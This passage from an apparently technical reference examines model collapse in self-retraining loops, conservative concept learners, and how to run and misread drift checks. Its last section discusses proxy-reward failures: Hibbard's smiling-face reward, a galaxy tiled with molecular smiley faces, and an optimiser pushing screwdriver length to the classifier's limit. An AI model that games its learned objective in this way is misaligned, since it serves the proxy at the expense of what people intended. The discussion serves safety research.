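Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models. If each model fits its data exactly, each round multiplies the error by the synthetic share, as in the example with odd bags. The error still disappears if the fresh share declines over time, as long as the sum of the fresh shares grows without limit. With fresh shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error shrinks toward zero. With 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it shrinks only toward half its initial size.

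Keeping old synthetic data dilutes new noise, but it also preserves old mistakes, which makes this correction much slower. If 10% of each new batch is real and the loop discards all earlier data, the error halves about every seven rounds. If the loop keeps everything, each halving takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Amin and colleagues find the same rate when a learner estimates an average from mostly synthetic data.

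These results support the idea that a loop can recover something that doesn't depend on the model. But they assume unlimited data and exact fitting. Under those assumptions even a purely synthetic loop would never change, so the results don't cover neutral drift or the distortions of the narrowing learner. Every relevant kind of input also has to keep appearing in the data. If α or β changes between rounds, three models are no longer enough to find the resting point.

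A signal can also be independent of the model and still be wrong. If all the fresh photographs come from one shop, the loop will recover that shop's range of bags.

### When the outside data comes from other models

Much of a model's outside data may come from other models. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) study networks in which each model trains on its own real data and on the outputs of others. A single model's best fit is a fixed point of its own loop, but in a network it generally isn't, because the other models' outputs pull the model away from it.

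Suppose one company's real bags average 30 cm and another's average 60 cm. Each company trains its model on equal amounts of its own real data and the other model's output. Both loops are stable, and the models' averages settle at 40 cm and 50 cm, each halfway between the company's real average and the other model's average. The gap has shrunk from 30 cm to 10 cm, and neither model has the right average for its company's bags. If 90% of each model's data came from the other model, the loops would still be stable, but the gap would be only about 1.6 cm.

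Their general bound for symmetric networks shows the same effect, with strongly connected groups losing more of their differences. In experiments with four image models, one had real images of all ten CIFAR-10 classes, while the others had only two or three each, such as cats and deer. Larger synthetic shares and denser connections generally made the models' outputs more alike. Models trained in isolation were an exception, probably because their instability made their outputs diverge.

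A network's stability depends on all of its models. The main stability guarantee requires errors to shrink around every cycle of models that feed one another, so a change in one company's training can remove the guarantee for the others. If a developer tested one model in such a network, the results would partly depend on the neighbouring models.

### Separating the concept from its supply

The stability of a mixed loop therefore depends partly on how much real data it receives. The same widening learner has a resting point with 10% real data but none with 5%. A larger share of real data also makes differences between learners harder to detect. With half real data, the narrowing and widening learners settle at 82% and 122% of the original variance, which a noisy experiment might not distinguish. With 10%, they settle at 47% and 1,100%.

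A check that compares how well two concepts survive a loop must therefore give both learners the same real data in the same proportions, or no real data at all. Excluding real data takes more than removing real examples from the training set. In *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) stabilise loops by discarding synthetic images that a classifier trained on real ones is not confident about. Such a filter is a form of selection, and it brings in information about real images even if every image it keeps is synthetic. Restarting each generation from pretrained weights can also bring in information from real data, as it probably did when Le's language models kept rare words that neutral drift should have removed.

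## Would a conservative learner be stable under self-retraining?

A conservative learner is usually not stable under self-retraining. It doesn't generalize beyond its examples, and almost every sample leaves something out, so its concept tends to shrink when it retrains on its own outputs. Some loose learners never change. A few very simple learners show both effects in a replace-only loop with no filter and no pretrained weights. The calculations for these learners are original to this reference unless the text names a source.

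### The tightest interval

Suppose bag sizes are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A learner sees n bags and takes the range from the smallest to the largest as its concept, which is the narrowest interval that fits the examples. It then generates n bags uniformly from that range, and the next learner does the same with those.

The n examples divide the old range into n + 1 gaps, which are equally long on average. The learner keeps the n − 1 gaps between its examples and loses the two at the ends, so

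expected new width = (n − 1)/(n + 1) × old width.

With 20 examples, the interval keeps about 90% of its width each generation, which leaves about 37% after ten. Each interval lies inside the one before, so the learner's only errors are rejecting bags that the original concept includes.

Most concepts involve more than one feature. If bags vary independently in ten features and the learner takes the tightest range for each, its concept is a ten-dimensional box. In one generation, each side keeps about 90% of its length, but the volume falls to (19/21)¹⁰, or 37%. After ten generations, less than 0.005% of the original volume is left.

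The interval eventually shrinks to a single point. *On beta distributed limits of iterated linear random functions* (McKinlay, 2015) cites a 1988 proof by Kennedy that the point's position follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to n, the number of examples per generation. With 20 examples, fewer than one chain in 1,000 ends outside the middle half of the original range, compared with 31% of chains with two examples. Chains of fitted bell curves end up about as spread out as the original bags, so the interval learner is much less likely to finish at an edge case, at least with a reasonable number of examples.

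The shrinkage also depends on whether the sample grows. If the sample starts at 20 and doubles every generation, the expected width never falls below about 82% of the original. If the sample size stays fixed, the expected width shrinks toward zero, even though the learner is just as conservative. Xu and colleagues' condition for growing samples also covers a one-sided version of this learner, which knows the lower end of the range and takes the largest example as the upper end.

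### Padding the interval

One correction is to widen each interval around its centre by a factor of (n + 1)/(n − 1), an increase of about 10.5% for n = 20. The expected width then stays constant, but the typical chain still narrows.

This happens because the changes in width multiply. If a width is equally likely to grow by half or shrink by half, the average change is zero, but one change of each kind leaves 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the original. The long-run result therefore depends on the average logarithm of the factors. For the tightest interval, this average is −1/n − 1/(n − 1). Padding adds the logarithm of the correction, so

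average change in log width = ln((n + 1)/(n − 1)) − 1/n − 1/(n − 1), or roughly −1/n².

For n = 20, this is 0.1001 − 0.1026 = −0.0025. The typical width takes about 270 generations to halve, but it goes to zero with probability 1. As with the unbiased estimate of a bell curve's variance, a few extremely wide chains keep the average constant.

Xu and colleagues simulated 10,000 chains of the bell-curve case, each with 100 samples per generation and a starting variance of 1. About 10% of the chains had a variance of 0.05 or less after 100 generations, and more than 70% did after 500. By then, the largest variance in any chain exceeded 10,000.

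Over ten generations, the padded interval would look stable. Its typical width falls by less than 3%, while chance typically moves a single chain's width by about 23% in either direction. But this stability makes the learner less conservative. In the first generation, the padded interval extends beyond the original range at one or both ends in 85% of chains, so it accepts bags that no example supports.

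### A loose rule and a memorised list

A chain of learners that prefer the shortest rule keeps "all odd numbers" forever. Each learner ignores which odd numbers it saw, so a small sample can't narrow the concept. Even one example per generation would preserve it if the learner considered only three rules: odd numbers, even numbers and all whole numbers.

The rule is less secure if the data contain mistakes. Suppose one example in 1,000 is even by accident and each learner sees 20 examples. The chance that at least one even number appears within ten generations is then 18%. If one does, the shortest rule that fits becomes "all whole numbers". That rule also persists, because 20 random whole numbers are almost never all odd. Most chains would show no drift in ten generations, but the rest would suddenly double the density of their concept.

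At the other extreme, a learner can memorise 3, 5, 13 and 19 and accept nothing else. Suppose it generates four numbers by drawing from its list at random, with replacement. Each number has a 32% chance, (3/4)⁴, of being left out, and all four appear only 9% of the time. If every learner gives equal weight to each number on its list, two thirds of chains have only one number left after ten generations.

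This is the narrowest concept that fits the data, but it quickly loses numbers when the learner retrains on its own samples. Increasing the draws to 40 per generation reduces the chance of losing a given number to about one in 100,000. If the learner wrote out its whole list instead of sampling from it, the concept would never change.

### A learner that prefers small concepts

A memorised list is narrow but isn't a simple rule. A Bayesian learner can come closer to Yudkowsky's definition by combining a prior that favours simple rules with a preference for smaller concepts among those that fit. Griffiths and colleagues used such a model in their amoeba experiments, but all their categories had four members, so the preference for smaller ones had no effect.

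This preference, known as the size principle, follows from assuming that the examples are random draws from the concept. If a concept has |h| equally likely members, the probability of drawing a particular sequence of n of them is

P(examples | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ,

or zero if any example lies outside the concept. A smaller concept therefore gains an advantage that grows exponentially with the number of examples. The assumption about random draws is correct in a loop without selection, because each learner really does sample from its concept.

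Suppose the learner considers two rules, "odd numbers below 100", with 50 members, and "odd numbers from 3 to 19", with nine. It gives the wide rule a prior probability of 80%. If it then sees 5 and 13, the odds of the narrow rule rise by a factor of (50/9)², or about 31. The narrow rule's probability rises from 20% to 89%. With four examples in the same range, it would be over 99%.

This learner is cautious at each step. But suppose it samples its rule from the posterior, every chain starts with the narrow rule, and each learner sees two examples. The chains must still return to the prior, so 80% of them end up with the wide rule.

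| Current rule | Chance of switching in one generation |
|---|---|
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 11.5% |
| Odd numbers below 100 | 2.9% |

After ten generations, 63% of chains hold the wide rule. The learner is cautious, but its concept has expanded.

The reason is that examples from the wide rule usually include a number above 19, which rules out the narrow rule, while examples from the narrow rule always fit the wide one too. An occasional switch to the wide rule is therefore hard to reverse, even though the learner favors the narrow rule whenever both fit. With four examples per generation, only 4% of chains hold the wide rule after ten generations, but the eventual share is still 80%. Griffiths and Kalish show that their result also covers data produced by learners that average over all hypotheses instead of choosing one.

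By contrast, a learner that always picks the most probable rule never leaves the narrow rule, given the same prior and two examples. It switches from the wide rule to the narrow one whenever both examples fall between 3 and 19, which happens in 3.2% of generations. Every chain therefore eventually settles on the narrow rule.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Stability is neither sufficient nor necessary for conservatism. The concept "all odd numbers" survives the loop but is not conservative, while the tightest interval and the memorised list are conservative but do not survive.

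These conservative concepts fail only because the samples are small. As n grows, (n − 1)/(n + 1) approaches 1, and a large enough sample will almost always include every item on a short list. But larger samples also preserve loose concepts such as the odd-number rule, and no sample size separates the conservative concepts from the loose ones.

Whether a concept survives depends on the learner as well as the concept. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" lasts forever with the Bayesian learner that picks the best rule, and it usually expands with the one that samples a rule. It shrinks with a learner that accepts only the odd numbers between the smallest and largest it has seen. All three start with the same boundary, so the differences must come from how they learn.

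### Comparing learners instead

The best reply is to drop the requirement that the concept survive. An experimenter could instead run several learners with equal sample sizes, calculate how much a tight learner's concept should shrink, and check whether each learner's concept moves inward or outward relative to that benchmark.

This works well for the intervals. With 20 examples, the tightest interval should keep 37% of its width after ten generations, while the padded one should keep about 100%, or 2.7 times the benchmark. That difference is more than four times the typical effect of chance on a single chain, so one chain of each would usually be enough to tell them apart. The odd-number rule also looks suspicious by this standard, because a small sample should have caused some loss.

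Equal sample sizes matter because the tightest interval shrinks more slowly with larger samples, as does the bell curve that Suresh and colleagues analysed. The interval's typical width halves in about seven generations with 20 examples and about 69 with 200. Otherwise, a loose learner with few examples could easily appear more conservative than a tight one with many.

There is also theoretical support for preferring errors that make a concept too narrow. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) studies a classifier that receives labelled objects one at a time. Each label is either true or a replay of one of the classifier's earlier outputs, and the classifier isn't told which. Only its mistakes on objects with true labels count.

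Suppose the concept is "bags above a certain size". The paper's conservative strategy starts by rejecting every size. When it receives a rejected size with the label "bag", it lowers its cut-off just enough to include that size. All its earlier concepts were at least as narrow as the current one, so none could have produced this label, and it must be true. With 100 possible sizes, the strategy makes at most 100 mistakes, and it never accepts a size that is too small. Dmitriev and colleagues prove that this mistake bound is the best possible, up to a constant factor. Without replays, a learner that repeatedly halves the remaining possibilities would make only about seven mistakes.

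A learner that reverses its earlier answers can do much worse. If it has both accepted and rejected an object, and the trustworthy labels are still consistent with either answer, replays can support both answers indefinitely.

This is good evidence that caution helps a learner cope with its own outputs, but stability isn't a sign of good learning. If the conservative strategy receives only replays, it makes no mistakes and learns nothing. Its concept stays the same because it keeps the old boundary, whereas the tightest interval shrinks because each learner starts over from a new sample.

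The guarantee doesn't require a narrow learner either. The general version of the algorithm can swap the roles of members and non-members, so for a simple cut-off, a learner could start by accepting every size and only ever remove sizes, with the same limit on its mistakes. The guarantee holds for both strategies because they never reverse a correction.

It is also harder for a learner to be cautious while keeping to a simple rule when the true concept has several parts. Suppose a concept consists of at most two ranges of sizes, and the learner has seen bags of 20, 40 and 60 cm. Any concept of this form that includes all three must fill the gap between two of them, so the learner has to guess which gap to fill. Dmitriev and colleagues use two ranges as an example in which replays can force unlimited mistakes on a learner restricted to concepts of this form. Their algorithm avoids this by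 accepting only the individual sizes it has seen, much like the memorised list.

Generators face a related problem. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) considers a generator that must repeatedly name a whole concept and eventually name only concepts that lie inside the true one. This is close to a formal requirement to be conservative. The paper proves that replays can make this task impossible when it would otherwise be possible, even with only finitely many candidate concepts.

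An example that is not from the paper shows how this can happen. Every candidate concept includes tote bags and two of the other three kinds, which are handbags, rucksacks and suitcases. Each kind has endlessly many bags. After seeing a tote bag, the generator guesses totes, handbags and rucksacks. Then a suitcase appears. It can't be a replay, so the first guess was wrong. But any later handbag or rucksack could be a replay of that guess. If the generator keeps seeing all four kinds, it can never tell which of the two belongs to the true concept.

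A conservative learner could still safely produce new tote bags. Racca and colleagues find that replays do no harm when there are finitely many candidates and the generator only has to produce individual new members. But one of their methods repeats the first example until enough distinct examples have arrived, so it would repeat that example forever in a loop that contained only the example and the generator's own outputs.

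### Where the comparison breaks down

Even with equal sample sizes, a more conservative learner's concept doesn't always shrink more. The next table shows four learners applied to the number example. They start with the concepts Yudkowsky listed, draw numbers with equal probability, and fit the same kind of rule to those numbers.

| What the next learner accepts | Members at the start | Average loss in one generation, 4 draws | Average loss in one generation, 20 draws |
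|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many | 0% | 0% |
| Odd numbers between the smallest and largest seen | 9 | 30% | 2.3% |
| Primes between the smallest and largest seen | 7 | 27% | 1.3% |
| Only the numbers seen | 4 | 32% | 0.3% |

With four draws, the memorised list loses the most. With 20 draws, it loses less than either range, because it has fewer members and each one appears more often. The range of odd numbers, which Yudkowsky counts as both simple and conservative, is then the least stable of the four concepts. An experimenter could correct for this by adjusting the number of draws to the number of members, but would need to know each concept's size, which is part of what the comparison is meant to measure.

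The expected shrinkage also depends on the number of features. An experimenter who assumes that a concept is a single range would expect it to keep 90% of its size after one generation. But if the learner fits a box with ten features, only 37% of the volume remains, and the experimenter could mistake normal sampling loss for a strong tendency to narrow. Nobody can simply count the independent features that a neural network uses to recognise a bag.

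Noise can hide or reverse the shrinkage, as it did with the bell curve. Suppose each size moves up or down by 0.1 at random before the next learner trains on it. The tightest interval then settles at a width of about 1.1 with 20 examples and about 11 with 200, compared with an original range of 1. The learner's rule is as conservative as before, but it now accepts many impossible sizes because it treats every example as correct.

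A concept may also fail to shrink because the learner's prior already favors it. If "odd numbers from 3 to 19" is the only odd-number rule a learner can represent, that rule is as stable as "all odd numbers" is for the learner that prefers short rules. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* assumes that a language model's inductive biases act as its prior. If so, a concept that doesn't shrink may show that the model has a strong prior for it, but not whether the concept is narrow.

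When the comparison does work, the loop may not be necessary. Suppose a learner pads its interval by 1% each time it is fitted. After ten generations the interval is about 10% wider than the benchmark, but chance typically changes the width of a chain by 23%, so the experimenter would need about 20 chains to detect the padding. Fitting the learner separately to ten samples from the original range would give an average padding of 1% with an uncertainty of 2.3%. The ratio of padding to uncertainty is the same in both cases, so for learners like this, ten separate fits provide as much information about the direction of drift as ten generations in a row. The loop can reveal more when the learner's behaviour changes as its concept moves, as with the Bayesian learner that rarely returns to the narrow rule once it has adopted the wide one.

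## How would one run a self-retraining check on a concept?

A self-retraining check measures which way a learner's concept drifts when nothing corrects it. Nobody has published a standard procedure, but existing experiments cover most of the steps. Suppose a developer wants to check an image generator's concept of a bag.

1. Collect real bags and divide them into core and periphery before training anything, for example by putting the more typical half in the core. A developer who drew the line afterwards could draw it around whatever had survived.
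2. Choose a judge, such as a classifier, that sorts each generated image into core, periphery or neither, and never retrain it. A judge that learned from the outputs would drift along with the concept and could miss the change.
3. Train each generation only on the outputs of the one before, without filtering them. Real data and filters both bring in outside information.
4. Fix the number of examples per generation and the sampling temperature, since both affect how fast a concept changes.
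5. Start from several different sets of real bags, for example one with 70% in the core and one with 30%. Comparing where they end up helps separate the influence of the examples from that of the learner.
6. Run many chains from each starting set, because chance can carry a single chain a long way.
7. Compare the chains with neutral drift to see whether the change is larger than chance would produce.

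Pretrained weights also bring in outside information, but restarting every generation from the same weights keeps that influence constant. The check then tests the learner and its pretraining together.

### Settings that change the result

Xu and colleagues describe the loop as a random walk in which the sample size sets the length of each step and the fitting method influences its direction. The check is meant to detect the direction, so every learner has to use the same sample size to keep the step length equal.

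Temperature controls how strongly a generator favours its likelier outputs. At temperature T, the generator raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so T = 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. Suppose a generator has learned to make handbags 60% of the time and rucksacks 40%. At a temperature of 0.7, the odds of a handbag rise from 1.5 to 1.5^(1/0.7), or about 1.78, so the next generator trains on 64% handbags. After six generations, temperature alone raises the share to 97%, even with unlimited samples and perfect fitting.

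Language models apply the temperature to each token, so its effect is harder to calculate, but it can be large. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) ran a small language model in an accumulating loop, and its error on held-out text grew about 90 times as fast at a temperature of 0.7 as at 1. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) compared six ways of choosing tokens in a fully synthetic loop. Beam search and always picking the most likely token caused the worst collapse. Plain sampling at temperature 1 had contrasting effects on different models, so it doesn't guarantee a slow decline. It is still the right setting for this check, because any other setting adds selection.

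Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that fixing the random seed can also produce a collapse that has little to do with the concept. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and experimenters often fix it to make their results reproducible. Liu and Han used vLLM, a program for running language models, which gives every request in a batch the same random draws if the user sets one seed for the whole batch. The shared draws favour some tokens at the same position in many unrelated texts, and the next model learns to favour them. If the seed stays the same, the next generation's draws favour those tokens again.

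When one seed was used throughout, the share of distinct four-word sequences in StableLM-2-1.6B's output fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. It fell only to about 0.95 when the seed changed every generation, and stayed above 0.99 when every request had its own seed. Liu and Han also examined data from a published collapse experiment with Gemma-2-27B. In one iteration, three quarters of the texts belonged to groups of 54 to 60 identical copies. This is consistent with seed reuse, but it doesn't show how much the problem affected that experiment's conclusions. A developer should therefore give every request its own seed and use new seeds in each generation and chain.

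### What chance alone would do

Suppose each generation trains on 128 bags, half of them in the core, and each generator exactly copies the proportions in its training set. Under neutral drift, the core's share stays at 50% on average, but individual chains spread out. Because expected diversity falls by a factor of 1 − 1/N per generation, the variance of the core's share after t generations is

p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵗ],

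where p is the starting share and N the number of bags per generation. With p = 0.5, N = 128 and t = 6, this is 0.0115, which gives a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. A single chain that ends with 40% of its bags in the core therefore shows very little. The average of 100 chains has an error of only about 1 point, so an average of 45% would be strong evidence of a push away from the core.

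| Bags per generation | Typical chance movement of one chain after six generations | Error of the average of 100 chains |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 23 points | 2.3 points |
| 128 | 11 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 0.1 points |

The first row matters because N counts only examples of the concept. Zhang and colleagues used mixed training sets of 128 T-shirt and bag images, of which only about 26 were bags.

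Larger samples reduce the noise, but they also reduce the effect expected from a conservative learner. For example, the tightest-interval learner trims the ends of the range. If the core is the middle half of the original range, its share rises from 50% to about 55% over six generations with 128 bags per generation, but by only 0.6 points with 1,000 bags. A slightly inaccurate judge could hide a rise that small.

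The formula also assumes that each round replaces all the data. If each round instead replaces a fraction α of the data with M new samples, Riis gives a one-round variance of α²p(1 − p)/M. Replacing half the data instead of all of it, with the same number of new samples, cuts the variance to a quarter.

Some neural networks behave like neutral copiers, at least on a simple task, so a neutral copier can be a realistic baseline. In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict sequences moving among 30 states. They then retrained it on 100,000 of its own predictions per generation until one state disappeared, and repeated this 100 times. The first loss came after 311 generations on average, and the spread of these times closely matched the prediction from sampling alone.

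Other networks also add noise. Zhang and colleagues show that variation between fits adds directly to the variance from sampling. If each generator randomly misses its training proportions by about 5 points, the typical movement of a chain after six generations rises from 11 points to 16. The developer should therefore calculate the error from the observed spread of the chains. A spread well above the baseline suggests noisy fitting, while a shift in the average suggests a bias in one direction.

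Under neutral drift, chains that start with 70% and 30% of their bags in the core stay 40 percentage points apart on average. If the gap shrinks to 20 points in six generations, the learner's own bias is moving both groups toward the same mixture.

### Forecasting six rounds from single fits

Running 100 chains for six generations takes 600 rounds of retraining, and a developer may want to repeat this for many settings. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that needs less computation to forecast how many chains would fail. A chain fails if it ends with less than half of the core's proper share.

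1. They ran a few short chains and saved the models' outputs.
2. From these outputs and fresh real data, they built training sets with a chosen number of rare examples, such as 5 or 10, and fitted a separate generator to each set.
3. They measured how much of each generator's output fell in the rare region and how much in its core.
4. From these measurements they calculated, for every number of rare examples in one training set, the probability of each possible number in the next.
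5. They applied these probabilities round by round, then used the single fits again to estimate how many of the final generators would fail.

The forecasts were fixed before the full chains that tested them were run. In one setting with points on a plane, the forecast was that 25.6% of chains would fail, and 26.4% did. For nine of the ten kinds of model tested, the average error was between 2.60 and 5.69 percentage points. One generation therefore often gives most of the information about the next six.

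The method also required fewer fits on the clothing images. Without added noise, it used 5,694 fits, and its forecasts had an average error of 4.0 points. Estimating the same risks from complete chains at other settings took 18,816 fits and gave an error of 6.4 points.

Single fits detect drift more efficiently than chains. Suppose every training set contains exactly 64 core bags and 64 peripheral ones, and the resulting generators put an average of 48.5% of their bags in the core, with individual fits varying by 5 points. Then 600 single fits would measure the 1.5-point loss with an error of 0.2 points. If the developer instead used the 600 fits to run 100 chains of six generations, and each generation lost the same fraction of the core, the chains would show a loss of about 8 points with an error of 1.6. The loss would be about seven times its error with single fits and five times with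 chains. The ratio is lower for chains because they include sampling noise, which the developer removes from single fits by fixing the proportions of core and peripheral bags.

The forecasts still needed some information from later generations, because they used saved outputs from as late as the fifth round. They also needed fits from a loop with the right kind of noise. In the bag experiment with noise and 72 fresh images, forecasts based on noise-free fits predicted a failure rate of 8.8%, but 35.4% of chains failed.

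### Does the learner keep behaving the same way?

Forecasts from single fits depend on the learner responding to a given training set in roughly the same way in every round. The standard DDIM sampler did not, and the average forecast error for it was 16.38 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed a stability probe. They measured the share of the rare region's outputs that fell in the core after round 3 (c₃) and after round 5 (c₅), and calculated

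log(c₅/c₃).

A value of zero means the core's share did not change between those rounds. A value of −0.10 means the core lost about 10% of its share in two rounds, and −0.15 means it lost about 14%. If the 95% confidence interval lies within ±0.10, the probe predicts that the forecasts will work. If the interval lies entirely above 0.15 or entirely below −0.15, it predicts that they will fail. Any other result is inconclusive.

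Standard DDIM, which had 47.4% outliers by round six, scored −0.195, a loss of about 18%. Cutting the sampling steps short raised the score to −0.047 and reduced the average forecast error to 4.91 points.

But Zhang and colleagues had used DDIM and four other models to set the thresholds, so catching DDIM was not an independent success. They then applied the probe to five new models before testing its forecasts. The probe predicted that four would be stable and was inconclusive for the fifth. Only two of the four forecasts met every condition for success. The other two had average errors below 6 points but failed because they put one or two settings on the wrong side of a 20% failure rate.

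These misses were small, and the requirement to classify every clear case correctly was strict. A larger gap in the evidence is that none of the five new models drifted as badly as DDIM, so the probe has not yet detected a serious failure its designers didn't already know about.

The probe's thresholds may also need to change for a replace-only loop. Zhang and colleagues included 40 fresh real examples in every training set of 128 and ran 768 chains per model. With 128 bags per generation and no real data, chance alone would typically change the logarithm by about 0.13 between rounds 3 and 5, so about four in ten single chains would fall outside ±0.10 even if the learner were unbiased.

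The probe tests whether a learner's response stays constant, but a constant response can preserve a bad concept. For example, if the core's share fell from 50% to 20% by round 3 and then stayed there, the score would be zero.

### How the check can give a false reading

A fixed judge can still hide drift if it makes the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose it recognises 90% of core bags and wrongly places 10% of other bags in the core. If the true core share falls from 50% to 30%, the judge's figure falls from 50% to 34%, which is close enough to be useful. But if the non-core bags in later generations are strange and the judge places 30% of them in the core, its figure falls only to 48%.

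Language models that grade other models have this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that combining judges reduces random disagreement but not shared biases. Its judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The most direct safeguard is to have people label some outputs from both the first and last generations, and measure how the judge's error rates have changed.

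Counting how many outputs belong to the class can miss a thinning core, as happened with the bags. Precision and recall, the usual measures of fidelity and coverage, can miss it too. Their standard versions draw a ball around each image in a space of visual features, with a radius that reaches one of its nearest neighbours. A generated image counts as realistic if it falls inside any real image's ball, and a real image counts as covered if it falls inside any generated image's ball. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, added increasing noise to the compressed codes of 5,000 photographs. The images became visibly worse, but precision and recall stayed at 1.00 because the balls were so large.

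A related measure, coverage, is the share of real images whose balls contain at least one generated image. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) notes that a few generated images can cover a crowded region, and that adding more may not raise the score. The core is usually the most crowded region, so a generator could lose most of its typical bags with little effect on coverage. *CADMA* (2026) also finds that measures based on this kind of geometry can systematically overestimate recall.

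Vashist and colleagues propose measuring the distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and from each real image to the nearest generated one. Both distances rose steadily with the noise. They are a better test of whether images have deteriorated, but they don't measure how often a generator produces typical bags. The second distance also falls when the generated set is larger, so the test needs the same number of generated images from every generation.

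A low FID, the score based on overall statistics, doesn't show that a generator has learned the whole distribution. In the same study, 10,000 real photographs chosen at random from ImageNet, less than 1% of its training set, had an excellent FID of 4.13.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, tested six pairs of measures on simple artificial data. All failed to detect a large difference in one feature when many other features were identical. This is a serious limitation for conservative concepts, because a poisoned burrito may differ from a safe one in a single feature. The developer should separately measure any feature that matters for safety, and use general scores only to supplement the core's share.

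Diversity scores can also stay high after the outputs stop making sense. In Liu and Han's experiment, Granite-3.3-2B produced strings of unrelated words in the second generation and loops of brackets and punctuation in the third. Each text still differed from the others, so the share of distinct four-word sequences stayed near 1.

A loop can be too short to show a problem. Zhipeng Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, retrained GPT-2, a small language model, on its own text. After three generations, its perplexity on real text had improved from 30.9 to 25.2, but its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its predictions, had fallen by 39%. By generation ten, perplexity had risen to 208. An experimenter who tracked only perplexity and stopped after three generations would have thought the model was improving. In five runs on children's stories, entropy fell below half its original value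 a median of two generations before perplexity had risen fivefold, the paper's threshold for clear damage. The size of that lead depends partly on these thresholds.

The number of generations needed also depends on the sample size. Benati and colleagues show that the average time until the first loss is proportional to the number of samples per generation. By the formula from Suresh and colleagues, a kind of bag with 20 examples in the first training set has less than a 1% chance of disappearing within six generations, so its survival over that period is almost no evidence about the learner.

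A check with too few chains can miss a real shift. With 128 bags per generation, the average of five chains has an error of almost 5 points, so a developer could easily overlook a 5-point loss from the core and call the concept stable. Shrinking the error to a third of that loss takes about 40 chains, and doing the same for a 2-point loss would take about 260. These figures are for a developer who judges several thousand outputs from each final generator. Judging only 128 would add about as much variance as running the loop for another generation.

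## Would a concept that survives the loop also survive optimisation?

Even with enough generations, enough chains and a reliable judge, a self-consuming loop only tests what a model usually produces. AI safety researchers proposed conservative concepts for a harsher situation, in which a machine searches all the members of a concept and picks the best one by some other standard, such as price. It may pick something the model would almost never have generated.

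### Tiny smiling faces

The standard example goes back to a 2001 article by Bill Hibbard, who suggested building machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. This recognition would then be built into more powerful machines, with human happiness as their reward. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile, and fill the galaxy with such pictures. If a molecular smiley face took 10,000 carbon atoms, about 3.5 × 10²³ of them would weigh as much as one 70-kilogram person, so a machine that maximises the number of smiles would get far more of them from smiley faces than from people.

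Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Even simple neural networks can learn that difference.

Yudkowsky argued in *Magical Categories* (2008) that being able to tell two things apart doesn't determine whether both belong in a category. Suppose a machine is trained on three smiles labelled "yes" and eight other things, such as frowns, cats and a boat, labelled "no". A rule that accepts only human smiles fits all eleven labels, but so does a rule that also accepts molecular smiley faces. A machine using the second rule could measure exactly how small a smiley face is, but nothing in its training made size relevant to the category.

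There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images measuring 256 by 256 pixels, and 2 to the power of that number of possible rules for dividing them into members and non-members. Each label eliminates half of the remaining rules. For any image outside the training data, exactly half of the rules that fit the data count it as a member, so the learner's inductive bias determines how it classifies that image.

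This answers Hibbard's objection, but it doesn't show that a real learner would prefer the rule that accepts smiley faces. Today's language models can easily explain why a galaxy of smiley faces isn't what Hibbard wanted. The more general worry is that a boundary can work well on ordinary cases and still misclassify unusual ones that a search would find. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) points out that image classifiers can be extremely confident about nonsense images constructed to fool them. A classifier that seems to recognise birds may therefore have learned some strange set of images that happens to include birds.

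A conservative concept of a smile might include only smiles on the faces of people experiencing pleasure. Arbital also describes conservative planning, in which a machine favours familiar ways of reaching a goal. A machine with both might still give people heroin, which already makes people smile. Arbital therefore presents conservatism as one safety measure among several.

### Sampling and searching

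Suppose each output has a one-in-a-million chance of falling in a dangerous region that the concept wrongly includes. A loop with ten generations of 10,000 outputs draws 100,000 in total. If the chance stays the same throughout, the probability of meeting the region at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

If one output in a million is dangerous, about nine in ten loops of 100,000 outputs would contain no dangerous output. A developer would need about three million outputs for a 95% chance of seeing one. If 100,000 outputs are all harmless, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 are dangerous.

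A search may find edge cases that the generator almost never produces. Suppose a generator's screwdrivers have an average length of 20 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm, while a classifier accepts any screwdriver longer than 4 cm. The shortest of 100,000 samples will typically be about 7 cm, and the shortest of a million about 5.5 cm. A search for the shortest accepted screwdriver can instead try 10 cm, then 5, 2.5, 3.75 and 4.4, which gets within half a centimetre of the limit in five queries. The loop has only about a 1% chance of producing a screwdriver that short in 100,000 samples.

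A search can also exploit advantages too small to show up in samples. If each millimetre of length costs a hundredth of a cent, an optimiser will keep shortening the screwdriver until the classifier rejects it. Taylor and colleagues quote the AI researcher Stuart Russell's more general point that an optimiser often sets variables missing from its objective to extreme values, even if people care about them.

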